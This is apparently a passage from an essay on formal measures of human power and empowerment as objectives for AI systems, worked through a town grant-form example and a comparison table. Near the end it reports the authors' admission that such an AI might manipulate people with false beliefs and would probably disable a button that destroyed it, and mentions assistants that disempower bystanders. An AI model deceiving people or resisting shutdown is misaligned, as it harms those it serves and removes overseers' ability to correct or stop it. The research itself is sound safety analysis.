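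From this model the AI calculates V(g), the probability that she would reach goal g if she had it. Her power is:

*W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over her possible goals*

Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, which favours reliable results. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses that share no outcomes, she can reach any one of four outcomes with a probability of ½, and her power is zero.

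A household might want to have the grant or to go without it, and it can always go without it. With the present form, its power is log₂(0.5² + 1²), or 0.32 bits. The longer form reduces this to 0.01 bits.

Power differs most clearly from empowerment when menus are long. Suppose each action on a menu achieves a different goal and a person has a β of 2. With six actions, she picks the right one 60% of the time, and her power is 1.1 bits. With a hundred, she picks the right one only 7% of the time, and her power falls to about −1 bit, while her empowerment rises from 2.6 to 6.6 bits. Heitzig and Potham show that power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) actions, which is six here.

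*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, their August 2026 follow-up, derives similar formulas from axioms. It also analyses an AI that asks for confirmation before it obeys an irreversible order. One confirmation is best for someone who errs 10% of the time and is fairly patient, because more would give her too many chances to cancel a correct order by mistake.

An AI that serves several people must also combine their power into one measure, since helping one can harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes assistants that raise a user's effective empowerment while making all of a bystander's actions lead to the same result. Heitzig and Potham's formula guards against this by giving the most weight to the people with the least power. If two people have one bit of power each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing hers.

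This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people and the setting Heitzig and Potham recommend, taking away one person's last bit is acceptable if the other two each go from one bit to more than two. The 2026 follow-up gives the general rule, in which a parameter ξ sets the degree of protection. ξ would have to be about 20 to keep a million other people's gains from outweighing one person's last bit, but Heitzig and Potham chose 1.

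The experimental evidence so far is slight. In a small gridworld, a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way without being told her goal. The 2026 follow-up is purely theoretical and leaves larger tests to a later paper.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might still manipulate people, for example by giving them false beliefs about one another if that helped them to coordinate. It would also probably disable a button that destroyed it, since people would have less power without the AI. They also warn of "wishful thinking" in the AI's model of human behaviour. If the model wrongly predicted that nine households in ten would finish the longer form, the AI would register no loss. To reduce dependence on the AI, they suggest making it plan as if it might at any time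 start acting at random or trying to reduce people's power. In the town, that would give it a reason to keep residents able to fill in the form themselves.

### Two errors about one form

People may leave an option unused because they don't want what it offers, or because they want it but give up. To see how the measures treat each case, suppose the town also lets households appeal against its decisions. Only one household in a thousand ever wants to appeal, but every household that wants to does so, and gains 500 units. The table shows the effects of lengthening the form and then abolishing the grant, and, separately, of abolishing appeals. It gives best-achievable value for a household that wants the grant or the appeal, and predicted value as an average over all households.

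| Measure | Longer form | Grant then abolished | Appeals abolished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-achievable value | 500 → 500 | 500 → 0 | 500 → 0 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Predicted value | 50 → 10 | 10 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 |
| Effective empowerment (bits) | 0.47 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0 | 0.01 → 0 |
| Heitzig and Potham's power (bits) | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

Measures of what households could do miss the harm of the longer form. In a town of a thousand households, 80 that would have received the grant now give up on the form and go without. One can agree with Estlund that giving up is not inability and still think that the town has taken something from them. A system designed to save money without reducing what households could do, as measured, could lengthen every form it handles.

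Measuring predicted conduct leads to the opposite error. If designers let the system ignore losses below one unit per household, it may abolish appeals, along with any other right of similar value that fewer than one household in 500 uses. Some of these rights matter most in rare emergencies. Others are useful partly because they are available, as when officials decide more carefully because someone could appeal. A full prediction would include that effect, but a prediction based only on how often people have appealed would not.

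Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the right to appeal full weight, however few households want to appeal, because it is based on what a household would achieve if it wanted to. The measure also falls when the form is lengthened. But once the form is longer, abolishing the grant lowers it by only 0.01 bits, so the measure gives least protection to an option that people want and have been giving up on. An AI that maximises power would still have a reason to shorten the form, but one that only has to avoid large losses would not. All three changes fail non-obstruction with realistic behaviour under Turner's 98% margin. If the test instead allowed any fall in probability of up to 0.1, abolishing the grant after lengthening the form would pass.

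A designer could keep separate figures for best-achievable and predicted value, and treat a fall in either as a loss. That would catch all three changes, but to protect the households that want privacy, it would also block automatic enrolment, which gets the grant to every household that wants it. The natural compromise is to enrol everyone and let households refuse. Refusing would probably take another form, and if half the households that wanted privacy never sent it, their chance of keeping their income private would fall from 1 to 0.5.
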